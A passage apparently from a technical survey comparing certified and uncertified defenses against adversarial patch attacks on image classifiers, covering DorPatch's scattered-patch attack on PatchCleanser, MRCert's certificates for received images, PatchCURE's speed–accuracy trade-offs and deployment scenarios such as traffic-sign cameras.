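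He et al. tested the attack on images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 1,000 correctly classified images in each test. They attacked the ResNets that Xiang's team had published with PatchCleanser and did not test any ViTs. The attacker could alter 3%, 6% or 12% of the pixels. In the ImageNet results below, PatchCleanser's masks are designed for one square patch with the same total area. LaVAN uses a single patch, and RP2 is an older attack that, like DorPatch, distributes its pixels.

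| Attack and share of pixels altered | Accuracy, no defense (%) | Accuracy, PatchCleanser (%) | Wrong label that passed certification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN, 3% | 6.2 | 89.1 | 0.0 |
| LaVAN, 12% | 0.0 | 81.6 | 0.0 |
| RP2, 3% | 0.0 | 56.4 | 0.8 |
| RP2, 12% | 0.0 | 22.2 | 0.8 |
| DorPatch, 3% | 4.4 | 10.2 | 49.8 |
| DorPatch, 6% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 69.7 |
| DorPatch, 12% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 75.8 |

When DorPatch altered 3% of the pixels, PatchCleanser returned the wrong label for about 90% of the images, and for half of all images the wrong label also passed the certification check. A wrong label can't pass Xiang's own check, which compares every prediction with the true label. The DorPatch experiments used the label-free check, which requires only that the predictions agree, and DorPatch can make them agree on a wrong label.

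DorPatch describes the share of certified wrong labels as comparable to, and mostly higher than, the share of clean images that PatchCleanser certifies. At 3% the two figures are almost equal, 49.8% and 50.0%, but DorPatch's covers only images that the model had classified correctly, while PatchCleanser's covers all test images. Counting only correctly classified images would raise PatchCleanser's figure to about 61%.

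RP2's wrong labels almost never passed PatchCleanser's certification, but RP2 lowered PatchCleanser's accuracy to 56.4% with 3% of the pixels and to 22.2% with 12%, far below its accuracy against LaVAN. These results from He and colleagues only partly support their claim that RP2 cannot evade PatchCleanser, since they show that scattering the pixels does considerable damage by itself. For the wrong label to pass certification, the pattern must also still work when partly hidden. When He and colleagues removed the part of DorPatch that ensures this, PatchCleanser's accuracy with 3% of the pixels rose to between 86.7% and 89.8%, and no wrong label passed.

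The attack also worked against uncertified defenses. With 3% of the pixels altered, a DenseNet kept 35.9% accuracy with LGS and 19.6% with digital watermarking, compared with more than 98% under single-patch attacks. None of these attacks took the defense into account. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helped more when the attack altered fewer pixels. At 3%, a network trained only on small perturbations kept 57.3% accuracy, while one trained with Wu's rectangles kept 29.6%. At 12%, their accuracies fell to 13.0% and 0.9%. DorPatch limits the overall size of its changes to stay inconspicuous, so it may resemble a small perturbation more than a rectangle does. The two networks also have different architectures, which could account for some of the gap between them.

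### Why the theorem still holds

PatchCleanser's theorem covers attacks that at least one mask can hide completely. DorPatch's pieces don't fit under one mask, so the attack doesn't disprove the theorem.

An attack outside the threat model can still fail. He and colleagues also ran LaVAN with a 12% patch against masks designed for a 3% patch, a case the theorem does not cover either. PatchCleanser still classified 76.2% of the images correctly.

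But the operator of a deployed system can't check whether an incoming image meets the conditions. Checking would require knowing which pixels someone has altered, and an operator who knew this could mask them. Certified accuracy on a labeled test set is an estimate of how often the system will withstand attacks that fit the threat model, on images like those in the test set. Xiang and colleagues explicitly do not aim to guarantee the result for an individual image "in the wild".

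Physical attackers aren't restricted to one region either. He et al. printed two photographs of street signs, stuck the pieces of a 12% pattern onto them and filmed them with a phone from different distances and angles. Over 1,000 video frames, PatchCleanser's accuracy was at most 2.4%. Under IAP, a single-patch attack designed to be inconspicuous, it was between 66.4% and 91.4%, depending on the mask size. The scattered attack took about 30 minutes to set up instead of 5, mostly because of cutting and preparation. The targets were flat prints, so the test provides little evidence about faces or other uneven surfaces.

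Keeping the model's weights secret offers some protection. With 6% of the pixels altered, patterns made for one convolutional network fooled another only 45.3% of the time. He et al. consider restricted access the best general protection for now. They expect adversarial training on DorPatch images to be effective but to require a lot of computation.

DorPatch also argues that every certified defense that relies on a bounded patch can be evaded in practice, but its experiments tested only one certified defense, PatchCleanser. It is uncertain how a ViT would fare against the attack. ViTs' predictions stay steady under masking, which raises their certified accuracy but might also help a scattered pattern keep its wrong label.

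### Certificates against several patches

A defender can extend both kinds of certificate to several patches, but the requirements soon become impossible to meet. In Salman's strip voting, a patch $m$ pixels wide reaches $m+b-1$ strips of width $b$. If $K$ patches lie far enough apart to reach different strips, together they can affect

$$\Delta_K = K(m+b-1)$$

votes, and the winner needs a lead of more than $2\Delta_K$. A patch covering 1% of the image is 23 pixels wide and reaches 41 of the 224 votes with 19-pixel strips. Four such patches can reach 164 votes, so a certificate would require a lead of more than 328 votes when only 224 exist. Three patches already rule out any certificate.

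The number of pieces matters more here than their total area. A single patch covering 4% of the image is 45 pixels wide and can affect 63 votes, compared with 164 for four separate 1% patches. Five squares of 7 by 7 pixels cover less than half a percent of the image, but each can reach 25 strips, and together they can affect 125 votes, which makes certification impossible. The five squares may not fool the model, but the voting argument can no longer rule it out.

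PatchCleanser has a different problem. Against $K$ patches, its first round has to apply up to $K$ masks at once, and certification has to check up to $2K$. With 36 mask positions and no repeated calculations, certification takes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2K}\binom{36}{i}$$

forward passes. The table compares the two methods for patches of 23 by 23 pixels.

| Number of patches | Votes reached, of 224 | Lead needed for a certificate | First-round masking, passes | Masking certification, passes |
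|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | more than 82 | 36 | 666 |
| 2 | 82 | more than 164 | 666 | 66,711 |
| 3 | 123 | impossible | 7,806 | 2,391,495 |
| 4 | 164 | impossible | 66,711 | 40,999,515 |

If each pass takes 16.7 ms, as it did for the undefended ViT in Xiang's tests, certifying one image takes about 19 minutes for two patches, 11 hours for three and 8 days for four. He et al. give higher counts, 198,000 passes for two patches and 25.5 million for three, because they count every pairing of two mask sets separately, although many pairings hide the same regions.

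More computing power wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the masks also hide more of the object. For 1% patches, each mask is 56 pixels wide and covers 6.25% of the image. Certification against four patches therefore requires the model to predict the right label even when eight masks hide half of the image.

He et al. tried two masks at once against DorPatch but skipped the second round because it would have taken too long. With 3% of the pixels altered and masks designed for 3% patches, accuracy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. With 6% altered, it rose from 1.2% to 3.1%. Two masks are far too few, since DorPatch can divide even the 3% budget into about 30 pieces.

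### Certifying an image that has already arrived

Even when an attacker uses only one patch of the expected size, the usual certificate answers a different question from the one an operator faces. Let $g$ be the defended classifier and $\mathcal A(x)$ the set of images that one allowed patch can produce from $x$, including $x$ itself. For a clean image with true label $y$, the certificate states that

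$$g(x')=y \quad\text{for every } x'\in\mathcal A(x).$$

The operator has no true label and only a received image $\hat x$, which may already contain a patch. The most that a check can establish is that

$$g(x'')=g(\hat x)\quad\text{for every } x''\in\mathcal A(\hat x).$$

This is still useful. If $\hat x$ contains one allowed patch, restoring the original pixels is also an allowed change, so the clean image belongs to $\mathcal A(\hat x)$. The returned label must then be the one the system would have given the clean image. *MRCert* takes this argument from a 2023 defense for semantic segmentation by Yatsura and colleagues.

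Strip voting's lead condition already provides this guarantee. PatchCleanser can't provide it for a successful attack within its own threat model, as *MRCert* proves. Suppose PatchCleanser certifies a clean photograph of a dog, and a patch makes the undefended model predict "cat". The mask that hides the patch produces the same masked copy from both photographs, so the prediction under that mask is still "dog". A label-free check that requires every masked prediction to match the unmasked one will therefore never certify the attacked photograph, even though PatchCleanser returns the right label. A check that ignores the unmasked prediction could certify the attacked photograph only if the patch stopped working under every mask, including masks that don't touch it.

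LaVAN's results agree with this, since PatchCleanser usually recovered the right label and no wrong label passed certification. DorPatch avoids the contradiction between "dog" and "cat" because no mask removes its whole pattern. The label-free check can therefore reject an image that PatchCleanser classified correctly after an ordinary patch attack, and approve one that PatchCleanser misclassified after a scattered attack.

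### How MRCert handles received images

MRCert, also a masking defense, assumes that every received image is either clean or contains one square patch of limited size. To choose a label, it tries these steps in order:

1. If the unmasked image's label stays the same under every pair of masks, return it.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks join it, and return that label.
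3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same when any two further masks join them, and return that label.
4. If no such pair exists, return the unmasked image's label.

MRCert issues a certificate only after a stricter test. A label from step 1 must hold under every set of three masks, and a label from step 2 must hold when any three further masks are added to the first. The extra masks are needed because the guarantee must cover every image one patch away from the received one. If the received image already contains a patch, some of those images contain two.

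*MRCert* also gives a condition on clean images, called round-trip certification. If a clean image keeps its label under every set of up to four masks, MRCert returns that label and issues a certificate for every version of the image with one allowed patch. The proof holds because, once a mask hides the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, and three further masks can't change the label. Guaranteeing certificates for images that already contain one patch thus requires the same condition PatchCleanser would need to withstand two patches.

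The same is true of strip voting. A first patch can reduce the lead by $2\Delta$, and the remaining lead must exceed $2\Delta$, so the clean image needs a lead of more than $4\Delta$. For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel strips, that is a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224.

The comparison on clean ImageNet images includes a ViT with this kind of voting and PatchCURE, the masking defense whose modified ViT MRCert uses.

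| Patch size and defense | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Round-trip certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16, strip voting | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| 16 × 16, PatchCURE | 81.6 | 63.5 | not possible |
| 16 × 16, MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| 32 × 32, strip voting | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| 32 × 32, PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | not possible |
| 32 × 32, MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

MRCert nearly matches PatchCURE's clean accuracy, but the extra masks lower ordinary certified accuracy by 5.7 points for the smaller patch and 13.9 for the larger. For a 32-pixel patch, only about one image in six has the full guarantee. The task is easier with fewer classes. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, round-trip certified accuracy was 87.4% for 16-pixel patches and 66.7% for 32-pixel patches.

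A separate test used patched versions of 500 ImageNet photographs. The attack was optimized against the undefended model with 80 random starts, without accounting for the defense. With 16-pixel patches, MRCert labeled 62.4% of the images correctly and certified the correct label for 44.2%. PatchCURE labeled 67.6% correctly but certified the correct label for only 12.8%. Among images on which the patch had fooled the undefended model, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1% and PatchCURE for none. With 32-pixel patches, the attack fooled the undefended model on every image. PatchCURE labeled 62.2% correctly and MRCert 49.0%, but MRCert certified the correct label for 24.8% and PatchCURE again for none. An operator therefore has to choose between getting more correct labels and knowing which ones are guaranteed.

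MRCert took 34 hours to certify the ImageNet validation set on one RTX 3090 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. It applies the masks inside the modified ViT, so it presumably doesn't need to rerun the whole network for each combination of masks.

MRCert assumes a single patch, which excludes DorPatch. *MRCert* sketches an extension to $N$ patches, without a formal proof, in which a round-trip certificate requires agreement under $2N$ masks. DorPatch uses dozens of pieces, so that many masks would hide most or all of the image. Masking more of the image may still make the attack harder, since fewer of DorPatch's wrong labels passed certification when PatchCleanser used larger masks. But MRCert will certify a wrong label if a scattered pattern makes the model predict that label under every set of three masks.

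## Accuracy, guarantees and computing cost compared

The modified ViT inside MRCert comes from PatchCURE, a defense designed to study how certification affects computation and accuracy. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate that many certified defenses need 10 to 100 times as much computation at inference as an undefended model. Those that needed less computation lost 30 points or more of accuracy. PatchCURE offers a range of settings between these extremes.

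### Small and large receptive fields

The receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can affect it. In a convolutional network that combines 3 by 3 neighborhoods, a feature in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels and one in the second layer on 5 by 5. In an ordinary ViT, every token's receptive field covers the whole image after one layer of global attention.

Defenses with small receptive fields limit how far the patch's influence spreads. They run the network once and combine the features in a way that tolerates a few corrupted ones. This is fast but less accurate, because each feature is computed from only a small part of the image. PatchCleanser keeps the large receptive field but has to run the whole network for every mask.

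For a patch $p$ pixels wide, fields $r$ pixels wide and a distance of $s$ pixels between neighboring fields, the patch can corrupt at most

$$p^f=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

features in one dimension. Strip voting uses the same formula, with the strip as the field. PatchCURE gives a ViT a small field by letting tokens attend only to others in their own group. The table applies the formula to a 32 by 32 patch and adds the clean accuracy of each network before any masking.

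| Tokens that attend to each other | Field, height × width in pixels | Groups the patch can reach | Share of tokens reached | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 196 | 224 × 224 | 1 of 1 | 100% | 83.7 |
| Two full columns | 224 × 32 | 2 of 7 | 29% | 79.4 |
| One full column | 224 × 16 | 3 of 14 | 21% | 77.4 |
| A block of 2 × 2 | 32 × 32 | 4 of 49 | 8% | 72.7 |

Local attention involves far fewer pairs of tokens, but rearranging the tokens takes time, and the column versions run at about the same speed as an ordinary ViT.

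### Where PatchCURE splits the network

PatchCURE uses local attention in the first $k$ of ViT-Base's 12 layers and ordinary attention in the rest. It runs the local-attention layers once, stores the resulting features and applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to them, so only the remaining layers run again for each mask. PatchCleanser's certificate still holds because local attention limits which features the patch can corrupt, and at least one mask hides them all.

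With $k=12$, only an averaging step and a small classifier remain after the split, and dozens of masks add almost nothing to the running time. With $k=0$, every mask requires a full run, as in PatchCleanser. If the remaining layers run $n$ times on average, the cost in forward passes is roughly

$$\frac{k}{12}+n\,\frac{12-k}{12}.$$

For the version with two-column groups, setting $n=8$ reproduces the published operation counts to within 10% for $k$ from 3 to 11. This value would be consistent with six masks, enough to cover every pair of neighboring groups, plus an occasional second round.

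Xiang and colleagues measured the speeds below on clean ImageNet images with an RTX A4000 graphics card. The certified figures are for one 32 by 32 patch. The last column divides each system's operation count by the 17.6 billion operations of an undefended ViT-Base.

| System | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Images per second | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, undefended | 83.7 | – | 191.7 | 1.0 |
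| PatchCURE, two columns, k = 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 | 1.0 |
| PatchCURE, one column, k = 12 | 76.3 | 47.1 | 182.0 | 1.0 |
| PatchCURE, two columns, k = 9 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 2.8 |
| PatchCURE, two columns, k = 6 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 | 4.3 |
| PatchCURE, two columns, k = 0 | 82.2 | 47.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| PatchCURE, one column, k = 0 | 82.5 | 53.8 | 8.3 | 12 |
| PatchCURE, 2 × 2 blocks, k = 0 | 82.5 | 61.6 | 2.0 | 62 |
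| PatchCleanser | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 | 68 |

The fastest version runs at 99% of the undefended model's speed and loses 5.4 points of clean accuracy, 4.3 of them because of local attention. Its certified accuracy of 44.2% is higher than Smoothed ViT's, and it uses a small fraction of the computation.

Moving the split mainly improves clean accuracy. Between $k=12$ and $k=0$, the two-column version gains 3.9 points of clean accuracy and 3.6 points of certified accuracy, but nearly all the certified gain is reached by $k=6$. Changing the shape of the masks brings a larger improvement, from 47.8% to 61.6%. A pair of two-column masks can hide 4 of the 7 column groups, or 57% of the image, whereas a pair of square masks hides at most 16%. There are also 36 square masks, compared with 6 two-column masks, which explains most of the slowdown.

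Extra computation can also go into a larger network. A ViT-Large with local attention throughout reaches 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58.0 images per second, about the same as ViT-Base with $k=9$, but it needs 1,203 MB of graphics memory instead of 516 MB.

Much of PatchCURE's reported lead in clean accuracy over earlier fast defenses comes from its newer network. Its three fastest ViT versions beat the original PatchGuard by 17 to 24 points of clean accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues ran PatchGuard with the same ViTs, that lead shrank to 1 to 2 points. The lead in certified accuracy was still 14 to 21 points, so masking the features does improve on PatchGuard's way of combining them.

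The fastest version is also the most sensitive to patch size. By the formula, a patch 34 pixels wide can reach three column groups instead of two, and a pair of masks then hides up to 6 of the 7 groups. With 2 by 2 blocks, a pair of masks for the same patch hides a smaller share, at most 18 of the 49 blocks.

Against two patches, however, $k=12$ needs less computation than PatchCleanser. It runs only the small final classifier for each combination of masks, while PatchCleanser needs hundreds of full passes in its first round. The block version certified 34.9% of images against two 32 by 32 patches and processed 165 images per second.

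### The systems side by side

The unmarked rows below share a model size, pretraining method and test machine. An asterisk marks a row that differs in model, pretraining, data or hardware, so its figures are not directly comparable with those in other rows. "Protected" means certified accuracy for certified defenses and accuracy under the listed attacks for the rest. Results are for ImageNet unless the row names another dataset.

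| System | Extra training | Inference cost in forward passes | Clean (%) | Protected (%) and patch | Evidence | Known failure or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch training, ResNet-20, CIFAR10* | About 13.5 to 30 times ordinary training | 1 | 91.2 | 54.9, 8 × 8 of 32 × 32 pixels | 33 gradient attacks | Longer attacks, larger patches |
| Small-perturbation training, DeiT-Ti* | Single-step attacks during training | 1 | 66.4 | 22.5, one 16 × 16 square | Patch-Fool | 0.7% with four squares |
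| LGS, Swin-S* | None | 1 plus a filter | 89.8 | 59.8, one patch | LaVAN with approximate gradients | 14% or less under adaptive attack on convolutional networks |
| DIFFender, Swin-S* | Prompts tuned on eight attacked images | 1 plus a diffusion model | 93.8 | 85.9, one patch | LaVAN with approximate gradients | Weak results on object detectors |
| STRAP-ViT, ViT-B/16* | None | About 1 | 80.1 | 78.8, 40 × 40 | One universal-patch attack | Adaptive attack hard to assess |
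| Smoothed ViT, 37-pixel strips* | 30 epochs | About 52 | 73.2 | 38.2, 32 × 32 | Certified recovery | Several separate patches |
| Smoothed ViT, 19-pixel strips, stride 10* | 30 epochs | About 3.4 | 68.3 | 36.9, 32 × 32 | Certified recovery | Loses certificates if patch reaches another strip |
| ECViT* | 120 epochs | 37 by its designers' count | 78.6 | 41.7, 32 × 32 | Certified recovery | Several separate patches |
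| PatchCleanser | Optional masked images | 68 on average, 666 at most | 82.5 | 61.1, 32 × 32 | Certified recovery | DorPatch, shown on ResNets |
| CertMask* | Masked images | 1,176 | 84.5 | 75.5, 32 × 32 | Certificate in doubt | Vote can return the wrong label |
| ViP with square masks* | None beyond the classifier | 145 | 83.7 | 74.6, 32 × 32 | Certified detection | Attacker can force alarms |
| MRCert* | Uses PatchCURE's ViT | Not derivable | 81.3 | 39.5, 32 × 32 | Certified recovery, also for received images | One patch only |
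| PatchCURE, two columns, k = 12 | Fine-tuning on masked features | 1.0 | 78.3 | 44.2, 32 × 32 | Certified recovery | Sensitive to patch size |
| PatchCURE, 2 × 2 blocks, k = 0 | Fine-tuning on masked tokens | 62 | 82.5 | 61.6, 32 × 32 | Certified recovery | Patch size and number fixed in advance |

The LGS and DIFFender figures cover only photographs that the undefended model classified correctly. ViP's clean accuracy does not account for false alarms. ViTGuard and Filtered-ViT don't fit the table, because ViTGuard's results are for how many attacks it catches and Filtered-ViT's clean accuracy is defined differently.

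Pretraining can change PatchCleanser's accuracy by about one percentage point. Its original ViT reached 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy, but the retest gave 82.5% and 61.1%, because Xiang and colleagues used only ImageNet-1k, while the original model was also pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. A one-point difference between rows with different pretraining is therefore weak evidence that one defense is better than another.

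Measured running times vary even more. Smoothed ViT with 37-pixel strips requires about 52 forward passes by operation count. It took 62 times as long as the undefended model in Salman's tests on an A100, and about 240 times as long in the PatchCURE tests, where it processed 0.8 images per second. Salman timed batches of 1,024 images and left out data loading, while the PatchCURE tests used batches of 4 and included it. These differences may explain part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from the implementations. The operation count is a better measure of the algorithm itself, but an operator should time the actual code.

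### A ranking that mixes guarantees with attack results

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare STRAP-ViT with seven other defenses and list all the results as robust accuracy.

| Defense | Patch | Listed "robust accuracy" (%) | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT-B | 32 × 32 | 39 | Certified accuracy |
| ECViT | 32 × 32 | 41.7 | Certified accuracy |
| PatchCleanser | 32 × 32 | 62.1 | Certified accuracy |
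| Dimension reduction | 40 × 40 | 62.6 | Accuracy under one attack |
| LGS | 40 × 40 | 70.6 | Accuracy under one attack |
| Jedi | 40 × 40 | 70.6 | Accuracy under one attack |
| ODDR | 40 × 40 | 74.3 | Accuracy under one attack |
| STRAP-ViT | 40 × 40 | 78.8 | Accuracy under one attack |

They conclude that STRAP-ViT outperforms the others "under similar settings", but PatchCleanser's 62.1% is a lower bound on its worst-case accuracy, while STRAP-ViT's 78.8% is an upper bound on its own. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) correctly labels PatchCleanser's figure as certified.

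STRAP-ViT faced the larger patch, so the difference in patch size doesn't explain its lead. A 40 by 40 patch has 56% more pixels than a 32 by 32 patch.

STRAP-ViT has no certified accuracy, so a fair comparison with PatchCleanser has to use accuracy under attack. PatchCleanser scored 77.2% and 69.9% in its designers' two tests, while STRAP-ViT scored 78.8% here and possibly as little as 65% under its own adaptive attack. The attacks differ too much to show which defense is better in practice, but these results don't support a lead of almost 17 points for STRAP-ViT.

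The ranking among the uncertified defenses is also unreliable. LGS, at 70.6%, ranks above PatchCleanser, although Chiang and colleagues had already defeated LGS on convolutional networks with an adaptive attack in 2020.

### A camera that classifies 30 images a second

At 30 images per second, the system has 33 ms for each image. On the A4000, an undefended ViT-Base takes 7.5 ms when it processes images one at a time, so there is time for about four forward passes. PatchCleanser takes 461 ms, and even a version with fewer masks takes 83 ms. The faster Smoothed ViT takes 177 ms. PatchCURE with two-column groups takes 10 ms at $k=12$, 14 ms at $k=11$, 21 ms at $k=9$ and 32 ms at $k=6$.

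The version with $k=6$ is just fast enough and has the highest clean accuracy of these four, 81.8%. But the timings are averages for clean images, and an attacker can force a second round of masking, as with PatchCleanser. With six masks and stored results, the remaining layers may have to run 21 times, for 6 single masks and 15 pairs. By the compute formula, an image would then take the equivalent of 11 forward passes at $k=6$, or about 83 ms, and 6 passes at $k=9$, or 45 ms, which are both too slow. At $k=11$, the worst case is about 2.7 passes, or 20 ms.

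A designer who must meet the deadline even under attack should therefore choose $k=11$, with 79.1% clean and 45.9% certified accuracy, or $k=12$, which leaves more time for other work. These estimates assume that running time is proportional to the number of operations.

STRAP-ViT and an adversarially trained model would also fit within 33 ms. STRAP-ViT's clean accuracy is about one point higher than that of PatchCURE with $k=11$, but the two use different ViTs, and STRAP-ViT offers no proof of robustness. There are no results for an adversarially trained ViT against the patches it trained on. PatchCURE is the only ViT defense in the table that offers a proof of robustness, runs fast enough for this camera and has a clean accuracy near 80%.

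The hardware may still rule it out. The A4000 is a workstation card, and Xiang and colleagues describe their tests as more suited to cloud use. In the PatchBlock experiments, an undefended ViT took 92 ms on a Jetson Orin Nano, so a camera with that computer would need a smaller network to leave time for any defense.

ImageNet accuracy may not carry over to the images a deployed camera captures. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs. With an ordinary ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 96.1%, but certified accuracy was only 4.8% against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A sign's class often depends on a small symbol in the middle, which one mask can hide. In a smaller network, the four central masks raised the error rate to between 50 and 59%, and none of the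 651 speed-limit signs was certified.

Training on images covered with pairs of the defense's masks raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy to 60.0% and lowered its clean accuracy to 93.7%. Half of the time, one mask came from the central part of the sign. Under patches optimized against the undefended model, the defended network was 85.7% accurate after this training and 74.6% accurate after ordinary training. The ordinarily trained network did slightly better without the defense, at 76.6%.

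Saxena and colleagues trained each model once and didn't test a ViT. Their result is still a reason for caution about PatchCURE's column versions, because their masks hide the full height of the image and would often cover a sign's whole symbol. A model for a traffic-sign camera would need its own training and certification tests.

### An offline check with a hundred passes per image

A service that checks uploaded photographs overnight can use more computation on each one. PatchCleanser averages 68 passes per image, which is within an average limit of 100. Its challenger-masking variant needs at most 71, so it also meets a limit of 100 that applies to every image.

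On the A4000, the fastest PatchCURE version processes 10,000 photographs in 53 seconds, while PatchCleanser takes about 79 minutes. On a labeled test set of that size, PatchCleanser labels about 420 more clean photographs correctly and certifies about 1,690 more. The extra time is easy to justify for an overnight job. A better training method could certify a few more photographs without slowing inference. Lyu and colleagues cite 64.9% certified and 82.4% clean accuracy for MSGreedyCutout, which appears to be PatchCleanser with the Greedy Cutout training developed by Saha and colleagues.

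If people can review rejected photographs, certified detection protects more images. Minority Reports with 36 masks reaches 74.3% certified accuracy, and its clean accuracy is also 74.3% when false alarms count as errors. This means that up to 2,570 of 10,000 unattacked photographs would raise an alarm or receive a wrong label. PatchCURE can use the same detection rule at almost 197 images per second, but its certified accuracy is only 64.7%, and the number of unattacked photographs with an alarm or a wrong label could rise to 3,530. Minority Reports is slower, but it may cost less overall if a person has to look at most of these photographs.

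The best choice changes again if the service must identify which individual labels are guaranteed. Strip voting can certify images that already contain a successful patch, which PatchCleanser can't do. With 19-pixel strips and a stride of 1, Smoothed ViT needs about 34 passes and certifies 38.3% of clean test images. The service would have fewer correct labels than with PatchCleanser, but it could record a valid certificate beside each label that has one, provided the photograph contains at most one patch of the expected size.
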